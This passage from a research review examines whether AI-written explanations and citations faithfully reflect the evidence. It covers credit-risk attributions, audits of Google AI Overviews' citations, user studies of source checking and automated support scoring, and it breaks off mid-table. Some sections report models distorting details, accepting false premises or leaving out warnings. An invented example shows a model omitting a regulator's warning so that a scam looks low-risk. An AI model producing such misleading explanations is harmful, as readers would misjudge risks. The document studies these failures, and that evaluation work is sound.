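Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that this single case from Phi-2, a small model released in 2023, doesn't show how often such errors happen. They attribute the errors to the model's prior beliefs about credit, such as that high incomes are good and that lending to new ventures is risky. That could explain the error about the venture, but not the one about income, because a belief that high incomes are good would have led the model to the correct direction. The second cause that Van den Bulck and colleagues found fits better, since the explanation presented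 every factor it named as support for the high-risk verdict.

The explanation gave the same conclusion as the system, so a loan officer who read it would have learned that the applicant was a high risk. In the terms used earlier, it had semantic agreement but poor faithfulness. It would have served the applicant less well, because it left out the obvious remedy of asking to borrow less than a full year's income.

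The system relied heavily on the lender's own grade for each loan and hardly at all on whether the applicant had defaulted before. But past defaults help to determine the grade. An explanation that cited only the grade would therefore describe the model correctly, yet it could mislead applicants into thinking that their past defaults had not affected the decision.

### When the direction itself is uncertain

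Sign accuracy is calculated as if the attribution were correct, but an attribution's sign can be unstable. Pratama and Tseng counted how often each factor had its most common sign across 100 applicants. The loan's share of the applicant's income had its most common sign for 79 per cent of them, while income had its most common sign for only 53 per cent.

This split could occur even if the sign was right for every applicant. Income may raise the predicted risk when combined with one loan size and lower it with another, and a good model should reflect that. But no general rule about income will work, so a language model that always defaults to describing a high income as a strength would be wrong for many of these applicants.

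Other results from the same system suggest that the direction given for a factor may be unreliable even for one person. Changing the inputs by about 1 per cent shifted the predicted chance of default by 7.8 percentage points on average, and by as much as 33 points. Two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them quite differently. LIME's top factor ranked eleventh in SHAP. If a small change in the case or the method can move a factor that far, it can probably also change a weak factor from slightly positive to slightly negative.

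Some sign errors are therefore more serious than others. In the audited loan, age had an attribution of −0.009, so close to zero that neither "raised the risk" nor "lowered the risk" describes it well. Saying that age made little difference would have been safer. Yet sign accuracy counts a mistake about age as heavily as a mistake about the size of the loan.

### Checking and rewriting

A program can find many of these errors by comparing an explanation with its table, then send the explanation back for correction. He and Martens built a repair loop that does this. A language model writes the explanation, an evaluator extracts the ranks, signs and values and reports which ones don't match the table, and the model then tries again.

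The loop was tested on 100 explanations of predictions about students, football matches, loans, diabetes and strokes. About 30 of them contained at least one error at the start. The best version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, cut the number of faulty explanations to 6 after one rewrite and 3 after two. Its evaluator reported only where an error was, not how to fix it. Versions that added a critic to give specific instructions left 8 or 9 faulty explanations.

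The critic's instructions were sometimes too narrow. In one case, an explanation listed four factors in the right order but introduced the last with "most critically". The critic told the writer to change the order and nothing else, so the misleading phrase stayed.

Most of the benefit disappeared when He and Martens added another model to improve the flow of the text. After two rewrites, 25 to 28 explanations still had errors. The added model's suggestions included grouping similar factors, which disrupted their order, and sometimes reversing a factor's direction to match common sense.

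The fall from 30 to 3 probably makes the loop look somewhat better than it is. The same model wrote the corrections and checked them, so an error the checker missed would count as a success. He and Martens also started from the worst of four sets of explanations, which left more room for improvement. However, some of the remaining errors were false positives, caused by the evaluator misreading vague wording such as "slightly" and "minor".

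Pratama and Tseng recommend a simpler safeguard for lenders. A program would check that an explanation names only factors it was given, correctly states the direction of each factor's effect and includes the most important factor. If the explanation failed, the applicant would get a standard template instead. These checks would have stopped the explanation that Pratama and Tseng audited. Like the repair loop, though, the checks test only whether the text matches the attribution, not whether the attribution is good evidence of risk.

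### Three faults in a citation

External sources are harder to check than an attribution table, because a source can be at fault in several ways. Suppose an explanation warns that two medicines are dangerous together and cites a source. The citation could have any of these faults:

| Fault | What a reader would find by opening the source |
|---|---|
| Poor source | An anonymous forum post describing a bad reaction to the two medicines |
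| No support | An official leaflet about one of the medicines that never mentions the other |
| Reversed conclusion | A clinical trial that found the combination safe |

The forum post supports the warning in that it says the same thing, but it is weak evidence. The leaflet is authoritative but irrelevant. Citing the trial is the most misleading, because its evidence contradicts the warning. The same fault could also make an explanation understate a risk, for example by calling the combination safe and citing a study that found it dangerous. Audits often report a single rate of bad citations that covers only one or two of these faults, so their results can seem to conflict when they measure different things.

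### Counting unsupported statements

Earlier audits found that citations often failed to support what AI systems wrote. *SourceCheckup* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) audited medical answers from seven language models and found that 50 to 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by their sources, as summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements had no support. An older audit of AI search engines, cited in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), found a full-support rate of 51.5 per cent.

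The error rate for whole responses is usually much higher than the rate for statements, because one bad statement is enough for a response to count as flawed. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, confuse the two when they describe the figure of 50 to 90 per cent as a share of statements, although it is a share of responses. In their own data, 11 per cent of claims had problems, but 58 per cent of the AI summaries they checked contained at least one such claim.

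Xu and colleagues studied the AI Overviews that appear above Google's ordinary search results. In March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches, about half of them on sport, and got 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages its overview cited.

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
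| The cited pages support it only loosely | 4.4% |
| The cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, when according to the cited source the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Contradictions come closest to reversed conclusions, but they also include wrong dates and numbers, so the 2.7 per cent does not measure how often overviews turn a warning into reassurance, or the reverse.

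Some of the apparent errors came from the audit itself. The researchers could not collect pages from social media sites, which might have supported some of the missing claims. If those pages had supported every claim they could have, the total of 11 per cent would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers saved the cited pages, so some claims that looked wrong had been right when Google made them.

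### Why a second audit found far more errors

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result from the same Google product. In September 2026, they entered 3,611 health questions written to test AI systems. They used a program to judge whether the cited pages supported each cited statement, and it found support for only 47.1 per cent of the statements it could check. For example, the answer to a parent's question about a child's bumped head included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

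The program was too strict, so the researchers corrected the figure. People who checked 100 of the statements accepted 67 of them. The program accepted 51 of those 67 (76.1 per cent), along with 3 of the 33 that people rejected (9.1 per cent). If *s* is the true share of supported statements, the program should accept

$$0.761s + 0.091(1 - s) = 0.471$$

which gives *s* = 0.567. About 57 per cent of cited statements therefore had support and about 43 per cent did not. The correction depends on only 100 statements, so the true level of support could plausibly lie anywhere from 45 to 69 per cent.

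Subject matter does not explain the difference between the audits. Xu and colleagues found that health was their best category, with 94.8 per cent of claims supported, although they had only 74 health overviews. Question length does not seem to explain the difference either, since Agnoli and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they kept only short questions.

Differences in how the studies count statements probably explain more. Xu and colleagues split sentences into single facts, while the overviews in the health audit had about seven statements in 283 words, or roughly 40 words per statement. A statement that long can easily contain several facts. If each statement contained four facts, 90 per cent of facts had support and errors were independent, about 66 per cent of statements would have full support.

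The audits also seem to have checked citations differently. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages attached to it, so a correct statement with the wrong link would fail. Agnoli's test is closer to what a reader experiences when clicking on a citation, while Xu's is better for finding claims that none of the overview's sources made. Researchers would have to apply both methods to the same overviews to show how much of the gap each difference explains.

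### Poor sources and wrong sources

A statement can be fully supported by its cited source even when experts would reject that source. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a service that answers questions about the European Union for people in Iceland, before a referendum on whether to resume membership talks. Five experts reviewed its answers. When the service searched the open web, the experts objected to at least one cited source in 65 of 187 answers (35 per cent), nearly always because they considered the source untrustworthy or irrelevant.

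When the service used only an archive of articles by experts, reviewers had far fewer objections, all about outdated material. But the archive dated from 2011 to 2013 and often lacked the answer. Telling the system which websites to prefer raised their share of citations only from 12 to 21 per cent. Readers also could not have judged whether an answer's sources were sound from how well written or relevant the answer was.

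In another audit, *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found signs of AI writing in about 16 per cent of the sources they cited. Such sources may still be accurate, but they can make a claim seem to have independent support when one language model is only repeating another.

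Whether Google's overviews cite worse pages than an ordinary search depends on which search results they are compared with. Agnoli and colleagues found that the top five results scored slightly better than the overviews' sources on four of six measures of quality. Xu and colleagues concluded that the overviews' sources were more credible than the first page of results as a whole, but when they counted only the top three results, those were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources. So the two audits agree fairly well about the links people are most likely to open.

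A system can also cite a reputable source that answers a different question. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. The best scored over 95 per cent. Failing to find the right source caused more than 70 per cent of the errors, and chatbots that found it nearly always answered correctly. They did worst on questions in Hindi, for which they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site. The English pages often gave different details, so an answer could match its cited source and still be wrong for the question.

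This study measured whether answers were correct, not whether citations supported them, but it suggests that good chatbots seldom misread a simple fact in the right article. When a question contained a subtle false assumption, models that had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions scored only between 19 and 70 per cent, and the most easily misled model accepted the assumption 64 per cent of the time. These chatbots sometimes fitted their answers to what they had been told, as the small models did when they distorted an applicant's details to fit a refusal.

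### Supported answers can still leave out the danger

Better citations would not necessarily make medical answers safer. Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against doctors' lists of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and found no relationship between these scores and the share of supported statements. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as those with them. One possible reason is that the model writes mostly from memory and attaches sources afterwards, but the audit could not test this.

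A simpler reason is that missing content accounted for 89 per cent of the points the overviews lost on accuracy. They earned only 21.6 per cent of the points for completeness. Checking citations cannot detect a missing warning, because there is no statement to check. An overview could describe a headache correctly and support every sentence with a good source, but never mention the symptoms that mean someone should go to hospital.

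Overviews also lacked citations more often when a mistake could do more harm. About 18 per cent of overviews for high-risk questions cited nothing, compared with 6 per cent for low-risk ones, though the difference was smaller among short questions. On 413 questions meant to test emergency referrals, the overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency 95 per cent of the time. But where doctors had listed specific false or harmful claims to avoid, 22 per cent of overviews made at least one of them.

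## Do people check the evidence, and do they notice when it fails to support the answer?

People rarely click the links to sources in an AI answer, but most will open evidence that is available in the same window. Reading it helps them reject wrong answers, although they still accept many. The studies, most of which used factual questions, measured clicks, agreement with an AI's answers, or how accurate people found a claim. None had readers judge how likely or serious a harm was.

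### How often people open a cited source

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI Overview, people clicked one of its cited sources in about 1 per cent of visits. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier account of the same data, 88 per cent of the overviews cited at least three sources.

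The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only clicks on the first three links and collected the overviews by repeating the searches in April, when some links may have changed. Many everyday searches also give people little reason to check. But when an overview contains an unsupported statement, as many did in the audits described earlier, few readers will learn of it from the sources.

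People also clicked ordinary search results less often when an overview appeared (8 per cent of visits) than when none did (15 per cent). That could have been because Google tends to write overviews for questions with short answers. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with a browser extension that hid the overviews from a random group of users for two weeks. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. These counts include clicks on the overview's own sources, so the citations did not make up for the loss. Their draft put the reduction at 38 per cent, and their later article for ProMarket put it at 39.8 per cent.

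People check more in experiments, where they have a task to get right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) placed three links below an AI's answers, and people opened at least one link for 26 per cent of those answers. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put two evidence documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Participants clicked a box to reveal each document, and 64 per cent of them opened both documents for every claim.

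| Study | Where the evidence was | What people opened |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Links in Google's AI Overviews | A cited source in about 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Web addresses that appeared on hovering | A citation for about 10% of cited answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Three links below the answer | At least one source for 26% of cited answers |
| Warren and colleagues | Two documents in the same window | Every document for every claim, by 64% of people |

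The last row uses a much stricter standard than the others. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 45 of the 308 people (15 per cent) opened a source for all four of their cited answers, and 189 opened no sources. In the study by Warren and colleagues, all but three of the 208 people opened at least one document.

Easy access probably explains much of this difference, but not necessarily all. The explanations in Warren and colleagues' experiment referred to the documents by number, and the task was to decide whether to use the AI's verdict, which encourages checking. People also seem to check more when they are observed. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources 64 per cent of the time.

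### Reading the sources or trusting their names

In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave each person eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each one and was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links, both or neither. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they generally didn't support Theta's wrong answers.

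The table shows the share of answers participants agreed with. Its last column gives sensitivity, calculated with the earlier formula by counting agreement with a right answer as a hit and agreement with a wrong one as a false alarm.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
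| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Sensitivity starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Sources raised it to slightly above zero, mainly by making people less willing to accept wrong answers. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. The last row most resembles AI explanations of risk that cite documents. People in that row still accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers.

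The sources helped even though people seldom opened them. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have responded to the credibility of the sources more than to their contents. The links showed full web addresses, including that of the CIA's World Factbook, so participants could recognise a reputable site without visiting it.

Agreement with wrong answers fell when participants had sources. Reading the sources explains this better than seeing a reputable name, which should make a wrong answer more convincing. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time if they had opened a source, 24.2 per cent if they had sources but opened none, and 19.5 per cent if they had no sources. They opened a source for only a quarter of the wrong answers that had them, but those cases account for a little over half of the total improvement in accuracy.

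The improvement among people who left the sources closed was 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, so it may be due to chance. The comparison also does not show that reading the sources caused the rest of the improvement, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or already doubtful. The names and contents of the sources may also have had opposite effects. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, which would raise agreement with any cited answer, while reading the sources would lower agreement with the wrong ones.

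When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time. A web page about South America's population contains the figures needed to check the claim about Brazil, but the reader has to find them and work out the proportion.

### Evidence in the same window

Warren and colleagues removed some of that work by choosing the documents and displaying them beside the claim. Each participant assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model predicted whether each claim was true or false and gave a level of certainty. Half of its predictions were wrong. One group also read explanations of the prediction, another read explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a third read only a sentence restating the prediction and its certainty. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research.

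They used 73.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 35.7 per cent of the incorrect ones, a sensitivity of about 1.0. That is far better than in the experiment with Theta, but Theta's questions were unusually misleading. Some of the documents also nearly stated the verdict. For the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as its construction uses, one document stated that the meme behind the claim misrepresented a professor's words. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much worse people would have done without them.

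People used more than a third of the wrong predictions, although nearly everyone had opened at least one document for each claim. The model's stated certainty was one distraction. Participants used 62.6 per cent of high-certainty predictions and 46.5 per cent of low-certainty ones, even though the researchers had selected the claims so that high-certainty predictions were right no more often.

Explanations made people check less. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 per cent of those who read explanations of uncertainty and 57 per cent of those who read explanations of the verdict. This did not clearly lead to more mistakes. The group without explanations used 35.5 per cent of the wrong predictions, the uncertainty group 32.1 per cent and the verdict group 39.5 per cent, and the differences were not significant. The explanations quoted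 the key passages, so some readers may have learned enough without opening both documents. But with about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in overreliance.

People who trusted the system less reported using the evidence more (r = −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Using the evidence may also have lowered people's trust, because the researchers measured trust only at the end, after participants had seen where the evidence contradicted the AI. Ding and colleagues' results have the same ambiguity.

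### Judging evidence without a source name

Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources so that familiar names would not sway people, and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants were unhappy with this, and some tried to judge a document's quality from its format, its language and, most often, its use of statistics.

One participant wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". No document named its source, so the numbers must have made the evidence seem respectable. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that people trusted citations with statistics most consistently. Written comments like this show what people said they looked for, but not how much numbers changed their decisions.

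Failing to check the evidence could lead people to misjudge a risk. Suppose a warning cites a document saying that 80 per cent of messages with shortened links are scams. The figure might come from a large sample of ordinary messages, or from messages that people had already reported as suspicious. In the second case it would greatly overstate the danger of a shortened link, yet look just as precise. A reader who knew where the figure came from could at least ask how the source collected its messages.

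### Full text, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of checking an AI's answers. Their 162 participants judged answers that a language model had extracted from news articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30 per cent of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation by another language model but no access to the article.

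The groups judged similar shares of answers correctly, but the group with explanations accepted far more answers overall: 86.5 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent for the full article and 64.7 per cent for the passages. These figures make it possible to estimate how many wrong answers each group accepted. Let *A* be the share of all answers accepted, *P* the share judged correctly and *f* the share of wrong answers accepted. Accepting a right answer adds equally to *A* and *P*, so only the wrong answers make them differ:

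$$A - P = 0.3f - 0.3(1 - f), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{A - P + 0.3}{0.6}$$

For the group with explanations, *f* is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 0.60. The last two columns of the table are estimates made this way.

| Aid | Time per correct judgement | Judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
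| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Generated explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

Readers of the explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as readers of the full article. This did not show in overall accuracy, because most of the answers were right and these readers accepted nearly all of those too. The three groups were similarly able to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity was roughly 1.8 to 2.0), so the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers. Saving 20 seconds does not justify this when an undetected error could lead to the wrong dose of a drug.

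Irons and colleagues gave participants good reason to defer to the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had prompted that model to justify every answer, although its explanations sometimes identified a wrong answer as wrong. Participants could not check the evidence themselves, so their errors show what happens when an explanation replaces it. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the evidence alongside the explanations, and the explanations did not significantly increase their use of wrong predictions. The tasks differed in many ways, but the results together suggest that generated explanations do the most harm when readers have nothing else to consult.

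The explanations also increased trust in the AI that had written the answers. Readers with explanations rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who had the full article. But they trusted the explanations no more than the other group trusted the article, so a survey measuring only trust in the explanation would have missed the effect.

Passages were a reasonable compromise, but participants who saw them rejected about 16 per cent of the right answers, compared with 9 per cent for those who saw the article. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the passages were too short to confirm it. A retrieved passage can therefore make a correct warning look unfounded if the sentence supporting it is elsewhere in the document.

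### Errors marked in red

In the second of two experiments in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, 90 people rated ten claims that a data-analysis chatbot made about website visitors, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the claims were wrong. People saw the claims either alone, with the computer code and its output, or with a citation panel showing the steps and results of the analysis.

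| What people saw | Average rating of right claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims alone | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citation panel | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without help, people rated the wrong claims slightly higher than the right ones. With citations, they rated the right claims almost five points higher on a six-point range. But participants did not have to look for the evidence or find the error, because the evidence panel was already open and the system had marked each wrong claim and the conflicting result in red. The experiment shows that people believe a correct warning when they can see the reason for it. It does not test whether they would notice the same mismatch if it were unmarked, or what they would do if the system missed an error and highlighted a wrong claim in blue, its colour for verified claims.

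The code is a better test of what people notice for themselves, because it had no such marks. Seeing it lowered the average rating of wrong claims by 1.6 points, even though 16 of the 30 people who saw it had little or no coding experience. The printed output may have helped. For example, one wrong claim was that the United States had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, when the calculation gave 1,844. Another kind of error was harder to see because the number in the claim matched the output. The claim was about visitors aged 45 to 70, but the calculation left out the age filter, so the number described all visitors.

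These ratings measure perceived accuracy, and participants made no decisions based on the claims. Exposing errors also lowered the chatbot's overall reliability rating, which was 0.77 among people who saw the citation panel and 1.80 among those who saw code. The lower rating was arguably better, since four of the ten claims were wrong.

### When perceived groundedness tracks support

Readers judge most accurately whether evidence supports an answer when the evidence is short and easy to access, the error is visible in the text, and they know something about the subject. Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring perceived groundedness directly. They asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each of Theta's responses justified its answer.

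When Theta gave an explanation without sources, participants rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost the same, at 5.52 and 5.51. Adding sources widened the gap a little, with ratings of 5.99 and 5.44. Across all the answers with sources, participants rated right answers 0.42 points higher than wrong ones when they left the links closed, and 0.96 points higher when they opened one. Even after opening a source, they rated the justification for wrong answers 4.08 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale.

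Readers can detect an error without checking a source when the explanation contradicts itself, as three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants still agreed with these three answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so some of the difference may come from the three questions involved.

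How much of the evidence a reader must combine matters more than its length. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the full text, selected passages and a generated explanation worked about equally well for simple answers, such as the location of the research. A reader can reject "Alberta, Canada" on seeing that the study took place in Scotland. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as its main finding, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than people with a generated explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but not significantly so. Most explanations of risk are like these harder answers because they involve weighing several cues or findings against one another.

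To benefit from seeing the evidence, readers need to be able to interpret it. In Cau and colleagues' inbox experiment, people usually followed the mistaken warning even though they had just seen the email. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants who relied on their own knowledge distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Knowledge also affects whether people look at an explanation. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 professionals who care for people with HIV. The participants tried a mock-up that displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus, and the factors behind the score. One clinician said they would open the explanation mainly when the score clashed with their own view of the patient. Wu and colleagues describe this as a wider pattern but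 give only that clinician as an example. The interviews record what people expected to do with a static prototype, not what they do in a clinic.

This uses limited time efficiently, but it can catch only the errors that the reader does not share. Suppose that a system sorts patients into two risk groups and puts 10 of every 100 in the wrong one, and that a clinician independently misjudges 20. The clinician would disagree with eight of the system's ten errors and look into them, but would accept the other two. The errors may not be independent, because the clinicians looked first at viral load and CD4 immune cell count, and the model behind the mock-up used the same kinds of measurement. If those measurements misled both the clinician and the system in half of the system's errors, the clinician would accept five errors without opening the explanation.

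## Can automated evaluation tell a citation from real support?

Automated evaluation can often detect whether a source supports a single sentence, although on difficult material its verdicts match people's only a little more than half the time. It is much less reliable when every sentence in an explanation is true but the conclusion is wrong. The studies of these tools compared automated scores with human judgements of support or accuracy, and did not measure readers' judgements of risk.

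### From counting citations to checking the conclusion

The weakest check counts citations. It finds sentences that have none, but it counts an irrelevant link the same as a good one. A slightly better check compares the wording of a sentence with that of its source. This catches links to unrelated pages but can miss contradictions, because "the two medicines are safe together" and "the two medicines are not safe together" differ by only one word.

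Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, measured how often similar wording causes errors in such a check. They mixed the passages behind a sentence with five others that shared many of its words but belonged to different questions. Ranking by shared words put a wrong passage first 22.5 per cent of the time, while a method that compares meaning did so 6.6 per cent of the time.

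A stronger check tests whether the source entails the sentence, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the sentence. Developers do this with an LLM judge or with small entailment models trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. The strongest check tests whether the explanation as a whole leads to the intended inference. An and colleagues call for this kind of check because a risk-diluting explanation can pass the weaker ones.

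Researchers usually summarise the results for single sentences in two scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their sentence}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{sentences that their citations fully support}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Useless citations lower precision, and sentences without adequate citations lower recall. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) also give half a point for partial support. In their example, an answer has one sentence with partial support, one with full support and one with no citation. Its precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and its recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. Some papers, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combine precision *P* and recall *R* into an F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both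 are high.

### Four supported sentences and a wrong conclusion

In an invented example, a detector flags an investment offer as a probable scam, and a language model writes this explanation, with a link after each sentence:

> The company is on the official company register. Its first investors received their interest on time. Its director has sold investments for 20 years. A ratings website puts the offer in its low-risk category.

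The table shows what else a reader would find in each source.

| Sentence | Also in the cited source |
|---|---|
| The company is on the official register. | It registered five weeks ago. |
| Its first investors received their interest on time. | None of them has managed to withdraw any capital. |
| Its director has sold investments for 20 years. | A court has banned him from running a company. |
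| A ratings website puts the offer in its low-risk category. | The company paid for the rating and supplied the figures. |

The language model also had a warning from the financial regulator that the company has no permission to sell investments, but left it out. Every cited source entails its sentence, so precision and recall are both 4/4, or 100 per cent. Yet the explanation suggests that the risk is low, when the evidence as a whole points strongly to a scam.

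As with Google's health answers, checking citations cannot detect the missing warning, but a separate score for completeness can. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public evaluations that NIST supports, also measures what share of the essential facts an answer contains. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system with the best support score (0.84) included only 6 per cent of the essential facts, the lowest share among the 20 systems that people scored entirely by hand. The most complete system included 39 per cent, but its support score was 0.36.

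Explanations that drop qualifiers pass automated evaluation because a source that contains two facts entails each of them separately. The company is on the register, whether or not the explanation mentions that it joined five weeks ago. A stricter judge might object that the shorter sentence is misleading, but whether it misleads is a different question from whether the source supports it.

Scoring each sentence separately also misses the impression that the sentences create together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They rearranged the true events in each summary to imply false causes. In one illustration, a man is violent, the couple separate, and the woman later goes out with someone else. If the summary mentions the outing first, it seems to have provoked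 the violence.

A method that used GPT-4o mini to check each fact separately scored 50.5 at telling accurate summaries from ones with the events rearranged, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The same model scored 64.2 when it judged each summary as a whole, the best result of any existing method tested. This suggests that checking facts separately can miss what makes a text misleading, though newer models may do better, and the result may not apply to summaries that leave events out.

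### From human raters to automatic scores

Evaluations of support began with human raters. Rashkin and colleagues defined their "according to" test in 2021, first for statements that make sense by themselves and then for statements that depend on context. To check "it is low risk", for instance, a rater must first work out what "it" refers to. The test applies to what a text states, not to everything a reader might infer from it.

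*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) used human raters to score the citations of AI search engines. On average, 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, ranging from 63.6 to 89.5 per cent among the engines, but only about half the sentences had full support.

The same year, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that replaced the raters with an entailment model. The model's decisions matched human ones 85.1 per cent of the time for recall and 77.6 per cent for precision. It was less reliable when it labelled a citation irrelevant, with people disagreeing about a third of the time. It could not detect partial support, so it rejected some citations that supported only part of a sentence.

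ALCE's precision rule can also penalise a useful second source. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence that made two claims and cited two passages. The first passage supported both claims and the second supported only one, so the rule counted the second as redundant. A reader might well want that extra confirmation for an alarming claim about risk.

### How closely automated scores match human judgement

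In the largest comparison, from TREC's 2024 evaluation, Thakur and colleagues had NIST's assessors and GPT-4o each judge whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. The assessors and GPT-4o agreed on 56 per cent of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. If both had used each label just as often but assigned it at random, they would have agreed on about 34 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect, was therefore about 0.33.

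GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, finding no support in 18 per cent of pairs compared with their 35 per cent. Of the pairs that the assessors had rejected, GPT-4o rated 44 per cent as having partial support and 17 per cent as having full support. A developer who relied on GPT-4o alone would therefore have missed most of the citations that the assessors had rejected.

Some of these disagreements came from the assessors' mistakes. Another person rejudged 537 of the disputed pairs. Among pairs the assessors had labelled without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 per cent of the time and with the original assessor 31 per cent of the time. Assessors sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage, or seemed to rely on their own knowledge of the subject. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit to a passage that only had a similar theme.

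For another 4,165 pairs, the assessors could see GPT-4o's label, and agreement rose to 72 per cent. The labels may have helped the assessors notice evidence, but the assessors may also have deferred to the AI, as people often did in the experiments described earlier. Having people review an AI judge's labels is therefore a weaker safeguard than having them label a sample independently.

Automated judges are better at ranking whole systems than at judging single citations, because many of their errors average out. In the 2025 evaluation, Upadhyay and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, ranked systems in much the same order as the assessors did. But it scored nearly all of them higher than the assessors had, and it misplaced some badly. It scored one system's recall at 0.79 instead of 0.48, which moved that system from 17th to sixth place among more than 50. Both years'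 evaluations checked only the first source cited for each sentence, so they could not show how well judges combine several sources.

Entailment models can do very well on one kind of text and fail on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein compared eight automatic scorers with human labels. The table shows how four of the scorers did on three sets of answers. Each number is the chance that the scorer ranks a supported sentence above an unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

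| Scorer | Short factual claims | Long answers | Experts' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
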